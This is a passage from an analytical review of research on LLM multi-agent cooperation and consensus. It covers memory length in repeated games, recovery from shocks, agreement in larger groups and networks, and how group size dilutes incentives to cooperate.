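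Longer episodes differed in more than their number of rounds. Each prompt showed the current round and the total number of rounds, so agents in longer episodes were also told of a later end. The prompt also included earlier messages, actions and private notes, so these agents eventually had more text to read. Yadav and colleagues report totals for whole runs, which don't show whether GPT-5-mini's agents slowed down partway through or worked more slowly from the start. Counts of tasks completed in each round would distinguish these two possibilities.

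### Long games and long records

Liu and colleagues studied much longer games, varying the history length from 0 to 80 while keeping the maximum length of each run at 500 rounds. They tested seven openly available models in four games, with three runs for each combination.

In their Prisoner's Dilemma, two agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 200 points if both cooperate and 100 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 300 and its partner gets nothing. In the Public Goods Game, three agents decide whether to put a point into a pool that grows by half and is then split equally. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two agents each claim between 2 and 5 points, and the agent with the lower claim gets a bonus at the other's expense. In the Trust Game, each player gets 10 if both cooperate and 4 if both defect. In all four games, agents do better in the long run if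 they keep cooperating.

Agents that could see no past rounds mostly defected. Cooperation was usually highest when they could see between one and five rounds, and often fell as they saw more. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, GPT-OSS-20B agents cooperated 92.1% of the time when they could see 2 past rounds, but only 20.6% when they could see 80. Liu and colleagues call this decline the "memory curse" and found it in 18 of 28 combinations of model and game.

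That count includes some small declines. Liu and colleagues classed a combination as cursed if it did not keep cooperation at or above 95% across history lengths. Mistral-7B in the Trust Game counts as cursed, although its cooperation rate fell only from 37.8% to 34.8% between history lengths of 2 and 80. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the same game counts as immune, although its rate dipped to 90.2% at a history length of 10. A stricter count still supports the main finding, since 15 of the 28 combinations lost more than 20 percentage points between history lengths of 2 and 80.

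Every run had the same maximum length, so these comparisons do not show what happens when T rises. Episode length does limit memory, though. In a ten-round test, an agent can see at most nine past rounds, so a history length of 80 works the same as a history length of nine.

The study's payoff figures also give some evidence about change over time. Liu and colleagues report a plain average over all rounds and a discounted average, in which each round counts 1% less than the one before. Over 500 rounds, the first 100 carry 64% of the weight in the discounted average but 20% in the plain one, so a higher discounted average means the agents did better early on.

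In the Trust Game, Gemma-3-12B's discounted and plain average payoffs are close with a history length of 2, at 8.79 and 8.59 points. With a history length of 80, they are 6.32 and 5.19. If payoffs had one level in the first 100 rounds and another afterwards, the long-history averages would imply about 7.3 points per round early on and 4.7 later, not far above the 4 points for mutual defection. GPT-OSS-120B shows a similar pattern in the same game, with averages of 9.88 and 9.78 for the short history and 6.00 and 4.75 for the long one.

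Agents with short histories kept cooperating over equally long runs, so time alone did not reduce cooperation. Agents with long histories cooperated well at first but less as their visible record grew. A short test would have missed most of that decline.

### The content of the record

A long history could harm cooperation simply by making the prompt longer. To test this, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the Trust Game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented ones in which both players cooperated. The table compares cooperation rates under this mixed history with those when agents saw two or 80 real rounds.

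| Model | 2 real rounds | 80 real rounds | 78 invented and 2 real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50.8% | 6.9% | 97.4% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 45.0% | 2.2% | 87.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 51.2% | 9.5% | 84.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 37.8% | 34.8% | 45.4% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 28.7% | 3.4% | 36.3% |

All five models cooperated more with the long, invented history of cooperation than with only two real rounds, which rules out prompt length as the main cause. The effect faded as the history included more real rounds. With 40 invented rounds and 40 real ones, Llama-4-Scout-17B's cooperation fell back to 11.6%.

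These results also fit a simpler explanation, that the agents continue whatever pattern fills most of the prompt. A long history would then preserve cooperation as firmly as defection. Some of the recorded reasoning is consistent with this explanation. In round 500 of one game, a GPT-OSS-20B agent just copied out the previous round's result, in which everyone had defected, and defected again. Under either explanation, something else must have caused the first defections.

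In a variation on the Traveler's Dilemma, the invented rounds included both extreme high and extreme low claims, in proportion to the agents' real choices. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation fell from 41.8% with an entirely cooperative invented history to 3.1% with the mixed one. Llama-3.3-70B stayed at 100%, which Liu and colleagues see as resistance to the record of defection. But Llama-3.3-70B had always made the highest claim in the original long-history runs, so if the researchers based the mixture on each model's own choices, Llama's invented history contained no low claims to resist.

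Liu and colleagues also paired agents with different history lengths. In the Trust Game, the agent that saw 80 rounds always cooperated less than its partner, which saw two, by 10 to 28 percentage points. Since they played the same game against each other, the difference must come largely from what each could see.

The three-player results are less uniform. Among GPT-OSS-20B agents, replacing one short-memory agent with a long-memory one cut the group's cooperation from 47.4% to 28.2%. Among Llama-4-Scout-17B agents, the same change raised it slightly, from 82.6% to 88.7%. Liu and colleagues describe distrust as contagious, which fits the GPT-OSS result but not the Llama one.

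### Does reasoning help agents forgive?

In the main experiment, agents had to write out their reasoning before choosing. The researchers searched this reasoning for forward-looking words, about the future and mutual benefit, and for words about risk and past patterns. At a history length of 80, forward-looking words made up about 50% of the matches in the immune combinations and 34% in the cursed ones. This is only a correlation, since agents whose partners cooperate have more reason to write about mutual benefit.

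Liu and colleagues therefore tried to change the reasoning directly. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 forward-looking passages from the Public Goods Game. At a history length of 80, cooperation in that game rose from 50.3% to 99.9%. It also rose in the games not used in training, from 85.3% to 100% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, from 34.8% to 100% in the Trust Game, and from 16.6% to 95.9% in the Traveler's Dilemma.

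The model may have learned to cooperate rather than to look ahead. The researchers did not select passages by the agent's action, but they report that 98% of the traces filtered for this style ended in cooperation. The paper's appendix lists the cooperative action as A0 in the Public Goods Game, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, so a model that had learned to answer A0 would score highly in all three.

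The Traveler's Dilemma is a better test because A0 is its least cooperative choice and A3 its most. The improvement in that game suggests that the model learned more than to choose a particular label, but at some history lengths, between 12% and 25% of runs still collapsed into defection. High cooperation between copies of the fine-tuned model also does not show how it would treat a partner that keeps defecting.

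Removing the written reasoning made large drops in cooperation less common. Between history lengths of 2 and 80, cooperation fell by more than 20 points in eight of the 28 combinations when agents gave only their choice, compared with 15 when they reasoned first. At a history length of 80, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation in the Trust Game was 100% without reasoning and 6.9% with it.

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning amplifies the decline. However, their headline comparisons use, for each model, the game in which reasoning hurt cooperation most. In the Public Goods Game, Gemma-3-12B cooperated 53.0% of the time with reasoning and never without it. Without reasoning, that model's behaviour was less sensitive to history, but only because it defected at almost every history length.

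The no-reasoning data also contain an anomaly at a history length of 3. Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rate in the Public Goods Game is 0% at a history length of 2, 79.2% at 3 and 0% at 5. With reasoning, it is 71.0% at 3. Several other models show the same pattern, so some runs labelled as no-reasoning may have included reasoning. Comparing history lengths of 2 and 80 avoids this problem.

All of these games had two or three players, and the newest of the seven models dates from 2025. The study shows that a long record can undermine cooperation in small groups of these models, but it does not show how common the problem is among stronger models.

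### Slips and repair

Liu and colleagues suggest that the decline begins when an occasional defection provokes retaliation, which then remains in the interaction history. Unforgiving strategies look safe in small tests and fail in large ones because every added agent or round brings more chances for a slip. Suppose each agent independently has a 0.001 chance of slipping in any round, and a single slip ends cooperation for good. Cooperation survives the episode only if none of the N agents slips in any of the T rounds, and the probability of that is 0.999 to the power N × T.

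Now suppose a group in breakdown returns to cooperation with probability *r* each round. Let *s* = 1 − 0.999<sup>*N*</sup> be the probability that at least one agent slips in a round, and let *c* be the share of rounds in which the group cooperates. In the long run, breakdowns must be as frequent as repairs, so *c* × *s* = (1 − *c*) × *r*, which gives *c* = *r* / (*r* + *s*). The table uses *r* = 0.2, so a repair takes five rounds on average.

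| Agents | Rounds | Chance that cooperation survives without repair | Long-run cooperative share with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 98% | 99% |
| 10 | 20 | 82% | 95% |
| 20 | 30 | 55% | 91% |
| 2 | 500 | 37% | 99% |
| 20 | 500 | less than 0.01% | 91% |

For 20 agents, *s* is about 0.0198, so the long-run share is 0.2 / 0.2198, or 91%. The formula does not contain T, so this share does not depend on episode length. A group that starts by cooperating drifts down to this level within the first 10 to 15 rounds and then stays near it on average. Increasing N lowers the share because larger groups break down more often.

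A test with two agents and ten rounds could hardly distinguish the two strategies. It would take about 50 runs, on average, to see one breakdown. The strategies differ in what agents do after a slip, and most runs of such a test contain no slip.

A perfect cooperation record is weak evidence of resilience if the agents never had to respond to a defection. This was true of four of the seven models in Liu and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, which cooperated in 100% of rounds at every history length from 1 upwards. In the Traveler's Dilemma, agents running one of those four models, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, sometimes undercut each other, and their cooperation fell from 88.9% at a history length of 2 to 8.0% at 80.

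A short history can let agents recover from a defection automatically. With a history length of 2, a defection drops out of the prompt after two rounds, and its effect ends there unless someone has retaliated in the meantime. With a history length of 80, the defection stays in the prompt for 80 rounds, and each retaliation stays for another 80. Liu and colleagues compare this forgetting to forgiveness in people and cite a 2021 experiment by Ma and colleagues in which very long memory also reduced human cooperation.

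The survival figures overstate the loss of output. With 20 agents and 30 rounds, 45% of runs break down, but many do so late, so the group still cooperates in 74% of rounds, averaged over all runs. Which number matters more depends on the task. In the fish pool, a breakdown that empties the pool ends the episode, but in the simulated company, the work done before a breakdown still counts.

Two of the assumptions may not hold for LLM agents. Copies of one model that read similar prompts may slip at the same time, so a larger group would have fewer independent chances to fail than the formula implies. Repair may also become harder as groups grow, because more agents have to return to cooperation at about the same time. Yadav and colleagues' results cannot show how group size and episode length combine, because no run had both 20 agents and 30 rounds.

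### Does it matter whether agents know when the game ends?

An announced end can undermine cooperation in a different way. In the last round of a Prisoner's Dilemma, there is no future cooperation left to protect, so a self-interested agent defects. If both agents expect this, they have nothing to protect in the second-to-last round either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first. Real agents may not reason that far back, but they may still defect near the end.

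This reasoning fails when agents don't know which round will be the last. Liu and colleagues told agents that each round had a 99% chance of being followed by another, so an agent could always expect about 99 more. In their Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that defects against a cooperative partner gains 100 points once. If the partner then defects for good, the agent earns 100 fewer points in every later round, or about 9,900 fewer on average. Cooperation would be worthwhile even with a 50% chance of another round. The expected number of remaining rounds is the same in round 400 as in round 1, so an approaching end cannot explain the decline in cooperation over time in the long-history runs.

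It is less clear how long those games lasted. Liu and colleagues write that each interaction continued with a probability of 0.99, up to a maximum of 500 rounds. Under that rule, runs would average about 99 rounds, and fewer than 1% would reach the maximum. But the paper's main experiment had 756 runs, and its 378,000 reasoning traces equal exactly 500 per run. The runs therefore seem to have lasted the full 500 rounds, and the 99% chance was probably only something the agents were told.

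Agents in Yadav and colleagues' simulated company did know which round was the last. But they gained nothing by withholding information, even in that round, so they lacked the usual reason to defect at the end. Neither study compares a known end with an unknown one. That comparison would require games of equal length in which defecting benefits an agent and the only difference is whether agents are told which round is last.

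End-of-game defection can make agents look more cooperative in longer episodes. Suppose agents cooperate until the last two rounds and then defect, however long the episode is. They cooperate in 80% of rounds in a 10-round episode, 93% in a 30-round episode and 99.6% in a 500-round episode. The rate rises only because the two rounds of defection are a smaller share of a longer episode.

### Recovery from shocks

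Chacon-Chamorro, Pinzón and colleagues (2025) studied repair more directly in *Evaluating Cooperative Resilience in Multiagent Systems*, by disturbing groups of people and groups of GPT-4 agents. Participants collected apples from six trees. Apples grew back depending on how many remained, and a tree that lost its last apple disappeared for good.

A bot trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by rewards) overharvested throughout each episode. One, two or three shocks also removed apples at random. In each shock, every apple on a tree with more than one had a 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 probability of being removed. These combinations gave nine scenarios, which every group played in order of difficulty. Some groups could communicate, people by voice and LLM agents by text.

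The researchers scored each group on the apples left, the trees left, how equally agents shared the harvest and how regularly each agent ate. They compared each measure with a baseline from undisturbed episodes throughout the decline after a shock and the recovery. A score of 1 means the group matched the baseline.

Human groups scored higher than LLM groups and stayed stable as shocks grew worse. LLM groups that could not communicate deteriorated sharply. Communication helped LLM groups in every scenario, but they still did badly when shocks were both frequent and severe.

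The resilience score reflects more than recovery, because a group that manages the trees badly even without shocks will also get a low score. This happens because all groups shared one baseline, built from the undisturbed behaviour of people and LLM agents together, which the researchers chose to make the groups comparable. Comparing each group with its own undisturbed episodes would better isolate the effect of the shocks.

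The order of the scenarios also makes the results hard to interpret, because the LLM agents faced the worst shocks when they had the most accumulated memories. They answered 20 reflection questions after each scenario and carried the resulting memories into the next. Chacon-Chamorro and colleagues conclude that the agents failed to use their experience. But their experiment cannot distinguish this from the possibility, suggested by Liu and colleagues' results, that a growing record of failures made the agents worse.

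The researchers then extended the episodes to 1,000 steps, four times the original length, and made apples grow back more slowly. Only people took part, because the LLM groups had consistently used up the apples before step 250. Human groups ended the long episodes with about 25% of the apples and 60% of the trees. Those that could communicate had resilience scores above 0.79 in every scenario.

There is thus no LLM result for the long episodes, and the human groups mainly show that a sustainable strategy exists. In the short episodes, people and LLM agents ate at similar rates, but the LLM agents left fewer apples and trees. Early consumption figures can therefore miss damage to the resource, as with the five agents who take 11 fish each. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so newer models might manage the trees better.

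### Surviving without making progress

A group can also survive a long episode but achieve little. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues, 2026) introduces ALEM, a simulated survival world in which agents explore, trade, craft tools and fight. Some tasks require several agents to act on the same target at the same moment. In others, one agent starts the work and another must finish it within a short time. Episodes last up to 10,000 steps.

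Many of the 13 models tested survived for long periods but earned low rewards. On the hardest setting, the models averaged 6.2% of the maximum reward. Three of the researchers, playing as a team, reached 22.1% on that setting after only 455 steps, and none of their characters died. They had designed the game and played only one session, but their result shows that lack of time did not hold the LLM agents back.

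General ability did not ensure coordination either. On the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 earned 11.8% of the available reward for ordinary tasks but only 4.2% for coordination tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro earned 13.8% for ordinary tasks and 17.5% for coordination tasks. GPT-5.4's agents traded with each other more often than Gemini's, so frequent small acts of help did not lead to completed joint tasks.

Part of the difficulty was recognising which tasks needed a partner. Gemma-4-31B earned 0.7% of the coordination reward when given only the rules of the underlying game, and 8.8% when also given the coordination rules and cues about particular targets. This is a competence failure that more rounds would not necessarily fix.

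The memory curse probably does not explain the lack of progress in ALEM. Tessera and colleagues gave agents a new prompt at every step, containing only the last eight observations and actions, their teammates' messages and a private scratchpad, so the visible history did not grow with the episode. They also found that memory helped when agents used it to maintain plans over several steps. In Liu and colleagues' games, by contrast, memory consisted of past choices and payoffs, and much of it recorded defection.

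The researchers did not compare different episode lengths, so the low scores do not show that coordination worsened over time. The scores also depend on how ALEM awards points. An achievement counts only the first time a team reaches it, so a team that repeats a safe routine for thousands of steps adds nothing to its score, though it would do well on a measure of survival time.

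## Can larger groups still reach agreement?

Larger groups of LLM agents can often still reach agreement, but unanimity becomes rarer and can take longer. Some published declines in agreement look steeper than they are, because the experimenters stopped every group after the same number of rounds or counted a group as failed if a single agent was wrong. In other experiments, almost every group agreed at every size, and group size mainly affected which option won.

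### Choosing a number together

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tests whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents can agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. Each agent starts with a random number. In every round, it proposes a number with a short reason, reads all the other proposals, and votes to stop or continue. The game ends once two-thirds of the agents vote to stop, or after 50 rounds. The group succeeds if every agent then holds the same number and it is one of the starting numbers. No agent benefits from one number over another, so none has a reason to hold out for a particular number.

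A simple script solves this task at any group size. Every agent announces its starting number in the first round, and all of them adopt the lowest one in the second. The highest possible success rate is therefore always 100%, so the measured rate is already a share of the maximum.

The LLM agents, which ran on two small open models, fell well short of reliable agreement. With no adversaries in the group, Qwen3-8B groups succeeded in 15.8% of runs and Qwen3-14B groups in 67.4%. Across both models, success fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Groups mostly failed by running out of time, and rarely by settling on an invalid result. The overall success rate was 41.6%, so if each group size had the same number of runs, groups of eight succeeded about 45% of the time, and most of the decline came between eight and sixteen agents.

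The strength of this evidence depends on the number of runs, which is unclear. Berdoz and colleagues report 25 runs per configuration and 600 in total, but three group sizes, two models and two prompts make 12 configurations, or only 300 runs. With 200 runs per size, as the reported total implies, the drop of 13.3 points is about 2.7 standard errors (a standard error is the typical size of chance variation in an estimate). With 100 runs per size, it is about 1.9, just under the usual threshold of 2. Neither count fits exactly, since 46.6% is not a whole number of runs out of 100 or 200. A decline is likely, but its size is uncertain.

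The prompt's wording affected success at least as much as group size did. One of the two prompts warned that malicious agents might be present, although there were none. Without the warning, Qwen3-14B's success rate rose from 59.1% to 75.4%, and groups agreed in half the time. In a separate test, the researchers added one to four real adversaries to eight honest agents. Success fell further, again because groups failed to agree rather than because the adversaries steered them to a bad number.

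### Too many agents or too few rounds?

When a larger group fails to agree within a fixed limit of 50 rounds, it may be unable to agree, or it may only need more time. Suppose a group has the same chance of reaching agreement in every round. A success rate of 46.6% within 50 rounds corresponds to a chance of about 1.25% per round, and a rate of 33.3% to about 0.81%. With 200 rounds, the same groups would succeed about 92% and 80% of the time.

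However, the chance may not stay constant. If some groups agree early and the rest get stuck, extra rounds would change little. Counting how many groups had agreed by each round would help distinguish these cases, as would allowing more rounds.

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) varied the round limit in a similar game with 15 honest agents running on Llama-3.2-3B, an even smaller model. Without adversaries, the groups agreed in 7 of 10 runs with 10 rounds, 8 of 10 with 20 rounds and 9 of 10 with 30. The increase is consistent with groups needing time to agree, but with so few runs it could easily be chance. With six or nine adversaries, groups almost never agreed at any limit, so time was not the obstacle there.

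That study mainly set out to test a remedy from classical computer science. Researchers proved in the 1980s that some procedure can guarantee agreement despite B adversaries if there are at least 3B + 1 agents in total. Fifteen honest agents should therefore be able to tolerate up to seven adversaries, but the LLM agents often failed to agree when there were two. Anand and Pappas then added a filter from the classical algorithms. Before an agent chooses, software removes the B highest and B lowest proposals from the list the agent sees. With the filter, groups agreed in nearly every run.

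The filter also seemed to help when there were no adversaries. Groups agreed in 10 of 10 runs when it removed the six highest and six lowest proposals, compared with 6 of 10 without it. This left at most three of the 15 proposals, so every agent chose from nearly the same few numbers near the middle. The agents may therefore have struggled because they had many equally good options to choose from.

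The adversaries in this experiment were easy to filter out because they were instructed to propose very high or very low numbers. Subtler adversaries might get past the filter. The researchers also kept the number of honest agents at 15, so they did not test whether the filter prevents the decline that Berdoz and colleagues found in larger groups.

### Networks of up to 100 agents

In both of these games, every agent can see every proposal unless a filter removes it, but in the consensus task described earlier, agents hear only from their neighbours. That task is one of five network tasks that Grötschla and colleagues took from distributed computing, the study of how separate computers solve a problem together. The table shows how often two models solved each task in networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents. The partial score gives credit for the parts of the network that are correct.

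| Task | What the agents must do | Gemini 2.5 Pro: solved | Gemini 2.5 Pro: partial score | Gemini 2.0 Flash: solved | Gemini 2.0 Flash: partial score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | All announce the same value | 99% | none | 85% | none |
| Leader election | Exactly one agent claims to be leader | 89% | none | 69% | none |
| Matching | Form pairs until no two free neighbours remain | 75% | 93% | 36% | 80% |
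| Colouring | Choose a group that no neighbour has chosen | 62% | 96% | 32% | 86% |
| Vertex cover | Pick coordinators so that every link has one, with none to spare | 73% | 92% | 16% | 75% |

Larger networks were given more rounds. For consensus and leader election, there were always enough rounds for any two agents to exchange information. For the other three tasks, agents had four rounds in networks of 4, five in networks of 8 and six in networks of 16. Even so, models generally did worse as networks grew. With eight agents, most models already found vertex cover hard, while most solved consensus.

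Grötschla and colleagues then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on networks of 20 to 100 agents, using the longer round limit for every task. Success fell smoothly as the networks grew and was close to zero on all five tasks at 100 agents.

The transcripts show agents failing more because they coordinated badly than because they were unwilling to cooperate. Some groups agreed on a strategy too late to carry it out, and in others each agent followed its own plan without telling its neighbours. Agents also trusted old information. In one matching task, two neighbours each told the other that they were pairing with someone else. Both plans failed, but the two never contacted each other again and both ended up alone. Agents were often helpful. One noticed that two of its neighbours had chosen the same group and warned them both without being asked.

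If the agents mainly lack a common plan, giving them one should help. *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination* (Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on colouring, matching and vertex cover by adding parts of a known algorithm to the prompt. Agents given partial pseudocode (an outline of a program in near-ordinary language) consistently did better than agents given only the task description. Llama agents often improved, however, while Qwen agents were largely insensitive to the guidance. Simple rules that use only local information helped more reliably than complex search procedures. The study compared kinds of guidance, so it leaves open whether a shared procedure would also stop the decline in larger networks.

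### When one mistake fails the whole group

The main scores of Grötschla and colleagues are all-or-nothing, so one wrong agent among 100 counts as a failure for the whole network. Scores therefore fall sharply as networks grow even if each agent stays equally reliable, as in the earlier test where a team took a target only if every agent chose it. The table assumes that each agent is right 98% of the time and that mistakes are independent.

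| Agents | Average number of wrong agents | Chance that all are right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.08 | 92% |
| 8 | 0.16 | 85% |
| 16 | 0.32 | 72% |
| 100 | 2 | 13% |

By the same reasoning, Gemini 2.0 Flash's 32% success rate on colouring, averaged over networks of 4, 8 and 16 agents, is what we would expect if each agent were right about 86% of the time. At that rate, a network of 100 agents would almost never succeed. The same rough calculation predicts success rates of at most 2% for leader election and matching with 100 agents. The near-zero results on these tasks therefore do not show that individual agents became less reliable in larger networks.

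Consensus is a possible exception. An 85% success rate in the small networks implies that each agent is about 98% reliable, which predicts 16% success with 100 agents. The observed rate was near zero, so a constant error rate per agent may not fully explain why large networks failed. The estimate is crude, though, because agents that exchange messages do not make mistakes independently.

Agents that run on the same model share habits, which help them agree but get in the way when they must choose differently. GPT-4.1 mini solved 99% of the consensus tasks but only 5% of the colouring tasks. Its partial score on colouring, the share of links on which neighbours chose different groups, was 58%. Random choices would have scored at least 67% on average, because each network offers at least three groups. A transcript from Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how this can happen. Several agents saw that too many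 neighbours had chosen Group 2, and all of them moved to Group 3 in the same round.

Grötschla and colleagues prefer the strict score because a partial score has to be compared with what guessing would achieve. But the strict score is the same whether one agent is wrong or fifty, so it is not enough on its own for studying scale. *Social Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) avoids this problem by measuring the conflicts that remain at the end of the colouring task, with 8 to 50 agents. However, it uses four rounds for every network size, so distant parts of a larger network have less chance to influence each other.

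### Larger groups can settle on a different word

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) studied agreement that emerges without any agent aiming for it. In its naming game, two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they differ. Each agent sees only its own last five encounters and is told to maximise its own points. The prompt doesn't mention a wider group.

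Groups nearly always converged on one word. The exceptions were large groups of Llama 3.1 agents with two of the eleven word pairs, and a few runs with small groups of Qwen agents on another pair. The typical number of rounds to agreement grew only with the logarithm of group size, so each tenfold increase in agents added roughly the same number of rounds. Each round contained as many encounters as there were agents.

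Group size had a much stronger effect on which word won. For the pair "White" and "African", single GPT-4o agents had no clear preference. Groups of three settled on "African" in 60% of runs, groups of ten in 72%, groups of 100 in 98%, and groups of 1,000 in practically all runs. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can fill everyone's memory with one word, but in a large group these matches average out, and a slight tendency in how agents respond to mixed memories decides the result.

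Groups can even settle on the word that their agents individually disfavour. Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay" before they had any memories, but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". A test with four agents would have led to the wrong prediction for larger groups.

The group size at which the outcome became fully predictable ranged from 2 agents, for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, for Qwen with "Black" and "White". Flint and colleagues could study groups this large because they simulated the agents from stored word probabilities instead of querying the model at each step. The simulations closely matched the results they got from groups of real LLM agents.

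The naming game differs from the test that produced near-zero scores in networks of 100 agents, so these results do not necessarily contradict those scores. In the naming game, a group counts as having converged when 98% of recent encounters are matches, so a few dissenting choices do not prevent convergence. Groups also had up to 1,000 rounds, and each agent has at most five encounters to consider, however large the group is.

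Large groups can also agree on false claims. In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) measured how eight small models revise their confidence in a claim after reading another agent's view, then used the measured rules to simulate populations of 10,000 agents. With four of the eight models, the population became confident in false claims. Outcomes depended mainly on the model and on how agents worded their messages, and the layout of the network explained almost none of the variation.

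The cause is a small bias that accumulates. If average confidence in a false claim starts at 30% and rises by one percentage point per step, it reaches 40% after ten steps and 100% after seventy. A ten-step test would end while the agents still doubted the claim.

### Is there a critical group size?

In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) proposed that each model has a critical group size, above which its agents can no longer coordinate. They tested models of that time, such as GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Each agent starts with one of two meaningless opinions, assigned at random. At each step, one agent reads a list of everyone else's current opinions and chooses its own. The simulation stops after each agent has had about ten turns.

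For nearly all the models, one formula describes an agent's choice:

P(m) = ½ [tanh(βm) + 1]

Here *m* is the first opinion's lead as a share of the group. If 60 of 100 agents hold it and 40 hold the other, *m* is 0.2. P(m) is the probability that the agent chooses the first opinion, and tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. β, called the majority force, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At β = 0, they choose at random. At β = 2, a lead of 60 to 40 gives a 69% chance of choosing the majority opinion.

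A lasting majority is possible only if β is greater than 1. Suppose all 100 agents choose again after seeing a 60–40 split. With β = 0.8, the expected result is about 58–42, so the lead shrinks and eventually disappears. With β = 1.5, the expected result is about 65–35, and the lead grows until another round of choices would be expected to leave it unchanged. This happens when *m* = tanh(β*m*), where *m* is the lead as a fraction of the group. When β is 1 or less, the only solution is *m* = 0, an even split.

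Unanimity takes a stronger majority force. When almost everyone agrees, the formula gives each agent a chance of about e<sup>−2β</sup> of choosing the other opinion. The expected number of dissenters among N agents is then about Ne<sup>−2β</sup>, which falls below one when β exceeds (ln N)/2. De Marzo and colleagues use (ln N)/2 as the threshold for full coordination, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

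This threshold rises with N even if the agents' behavior doesn't change, for the same reason that all-or-nothing scores fall. With β = 2, a group of 10 has about 0.2 dissenters on average, and a group of 1,000 has roughly 20. The larger group would almost never be unanimous, but about 98% of its members would agree.

For most models, β also fell as the list of opinions grew longer. It dropped below the rising threshold at a critical size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet stayed above the threshold even with 1,000 agents. Below the threshold, the time needed for unanimity grows exponentially with group size, so a large group would not reach it in any practical number of rounds.

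Itkin (2026), in *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling*, uses the weaker condition, that β must stay above 1. Since this condition does not depend on N, he argues that a critical size can exist only if β falls below 1 as groups grow. He repeated the measurement on six models. For GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B, β declined with list length, and he estimated critical sizes of roughly 900 to 1,600 agents. For the newer models Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2, and for DeepSeek's chat model, β did not decline, so by this definition they have no critical size.

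Whether large groups of DeepSeek agents can agree depends on the definition of agreement. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9 for every group size. Under the weaker condition, its agents can sustain a majority in a group of any size, but under the threshold of De Marzo and colleagues, they lose full coordination above about 45 agents, since (ln 45)/2 is 1.9. The formula predicts about 97% agreement in a very large group, which is a sustained majority but not full coordination. It may also understate agreement, because Itkin found that agents always followed a majority of 75% to 25%, while the formula with β = 1.9 predicts only an 87% chance that they would.

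Itkin attributes the decline in β to perception. In his tests, agents recognised a large majority at every list length, but followed a narrow one less reliably as the list grew. When he gave GPT-4o the number of agents on each side along with the list, its β stopped declining and the critical size disappeared. This is good evidence that the agents had trouble getting a count from a long list, rather than acting on that count.

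The evidence that they could not identify the majority is weaker. When Itkin asked GPT-4o only which opinion was more common, its performance did not decline with list length. De Marzo and colleagues likewise found no major differences in simple counting tasks across models or list lengths. Agents may therefore be able to identify a narrow majority when asked, but not count when choosing their own opinion. Instructing them to count before choosing, without supplying the numbers, would test this explanation.

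## Does group size undo cooperation when agents gain by defecting?

When agents gain by defecting, larger groups usually cooperate less. Part of this decline is rational for self-interested agents, because adding agents often shrinks each one's reward for cooperating. Better evidence of brittleness is that agents instructed to serve the group still did badly in a group of 64.

### How size changes the incentive

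In a variant of the public goods game described earlier, each agent keeps or contributes a point, and contributions double before being split equally among all N agents. Each contributed point pays the group two points but returns only 2/N of a point to the giver, who loses 1 − 2/N of a point by contributing. That loss is 0.50 with four agents, 0.97 with 64 and 0.99 with 256.

A selfish agent might still contribute if doing so encouraged others to contribute later. Each contribution by another agent is worth 2/N to it, so it needs to prompt (N − 2)/2 extra contributions to break even. That is one extra contribution with four agents and 31 with 64.

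In a threshold game, by contrast, suppose each agent can keep one point or contribute it, and everyone receives two points if at least half the group contributes. A contribution then matters only if the group would be exactly one short without it. If each of the others contributes with probability one half, the chance of being decisive is 0.375 with four agents and about 0.10 with 64. Contributing gives up one point and gains two if decisive, so it raises an agent's expected score only if this chance is above one half. However, if exactly half the group contributes and everyone expects this to continue, each contributor is decisive at any group size, so cooperation is still stable in a large group, although harder to reach.

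*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses both of these games and a third, in which agents harvest a shared resource that regrows. Each agent takes either its sustainable share or twice that. The table, calculated from the rules, shows how the incentives change with group size. The last column shows how much the next round's stock falls if one agent takes double its share from a full stock.

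| Agents | Net cost of contributing one point | Chance of being decisive | Fall in stock after one agent takes double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.375 | 15.6% |
| 16 | 0.88 | 0.20 | 3.3% |
| 64 | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.8% |
| 256 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.2% |

The common cause is incentive dilution. As a group grows, the benefit of one agent's restraint spreads over more agents, while that agent still bears the whole loss. A selfish agent that cooperates less in a larger group may therefore be responding correctly to its incentives.

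In the public goods game, a contribution adds one point to the group's total at every group size, so dilution gives an agent whose goal is that total no reason to contribute less. If cooperation falls among such agents as the group grows, that is better evidence of a brittle strategy than the same fall among selfish agents.

### Strategies written as programs

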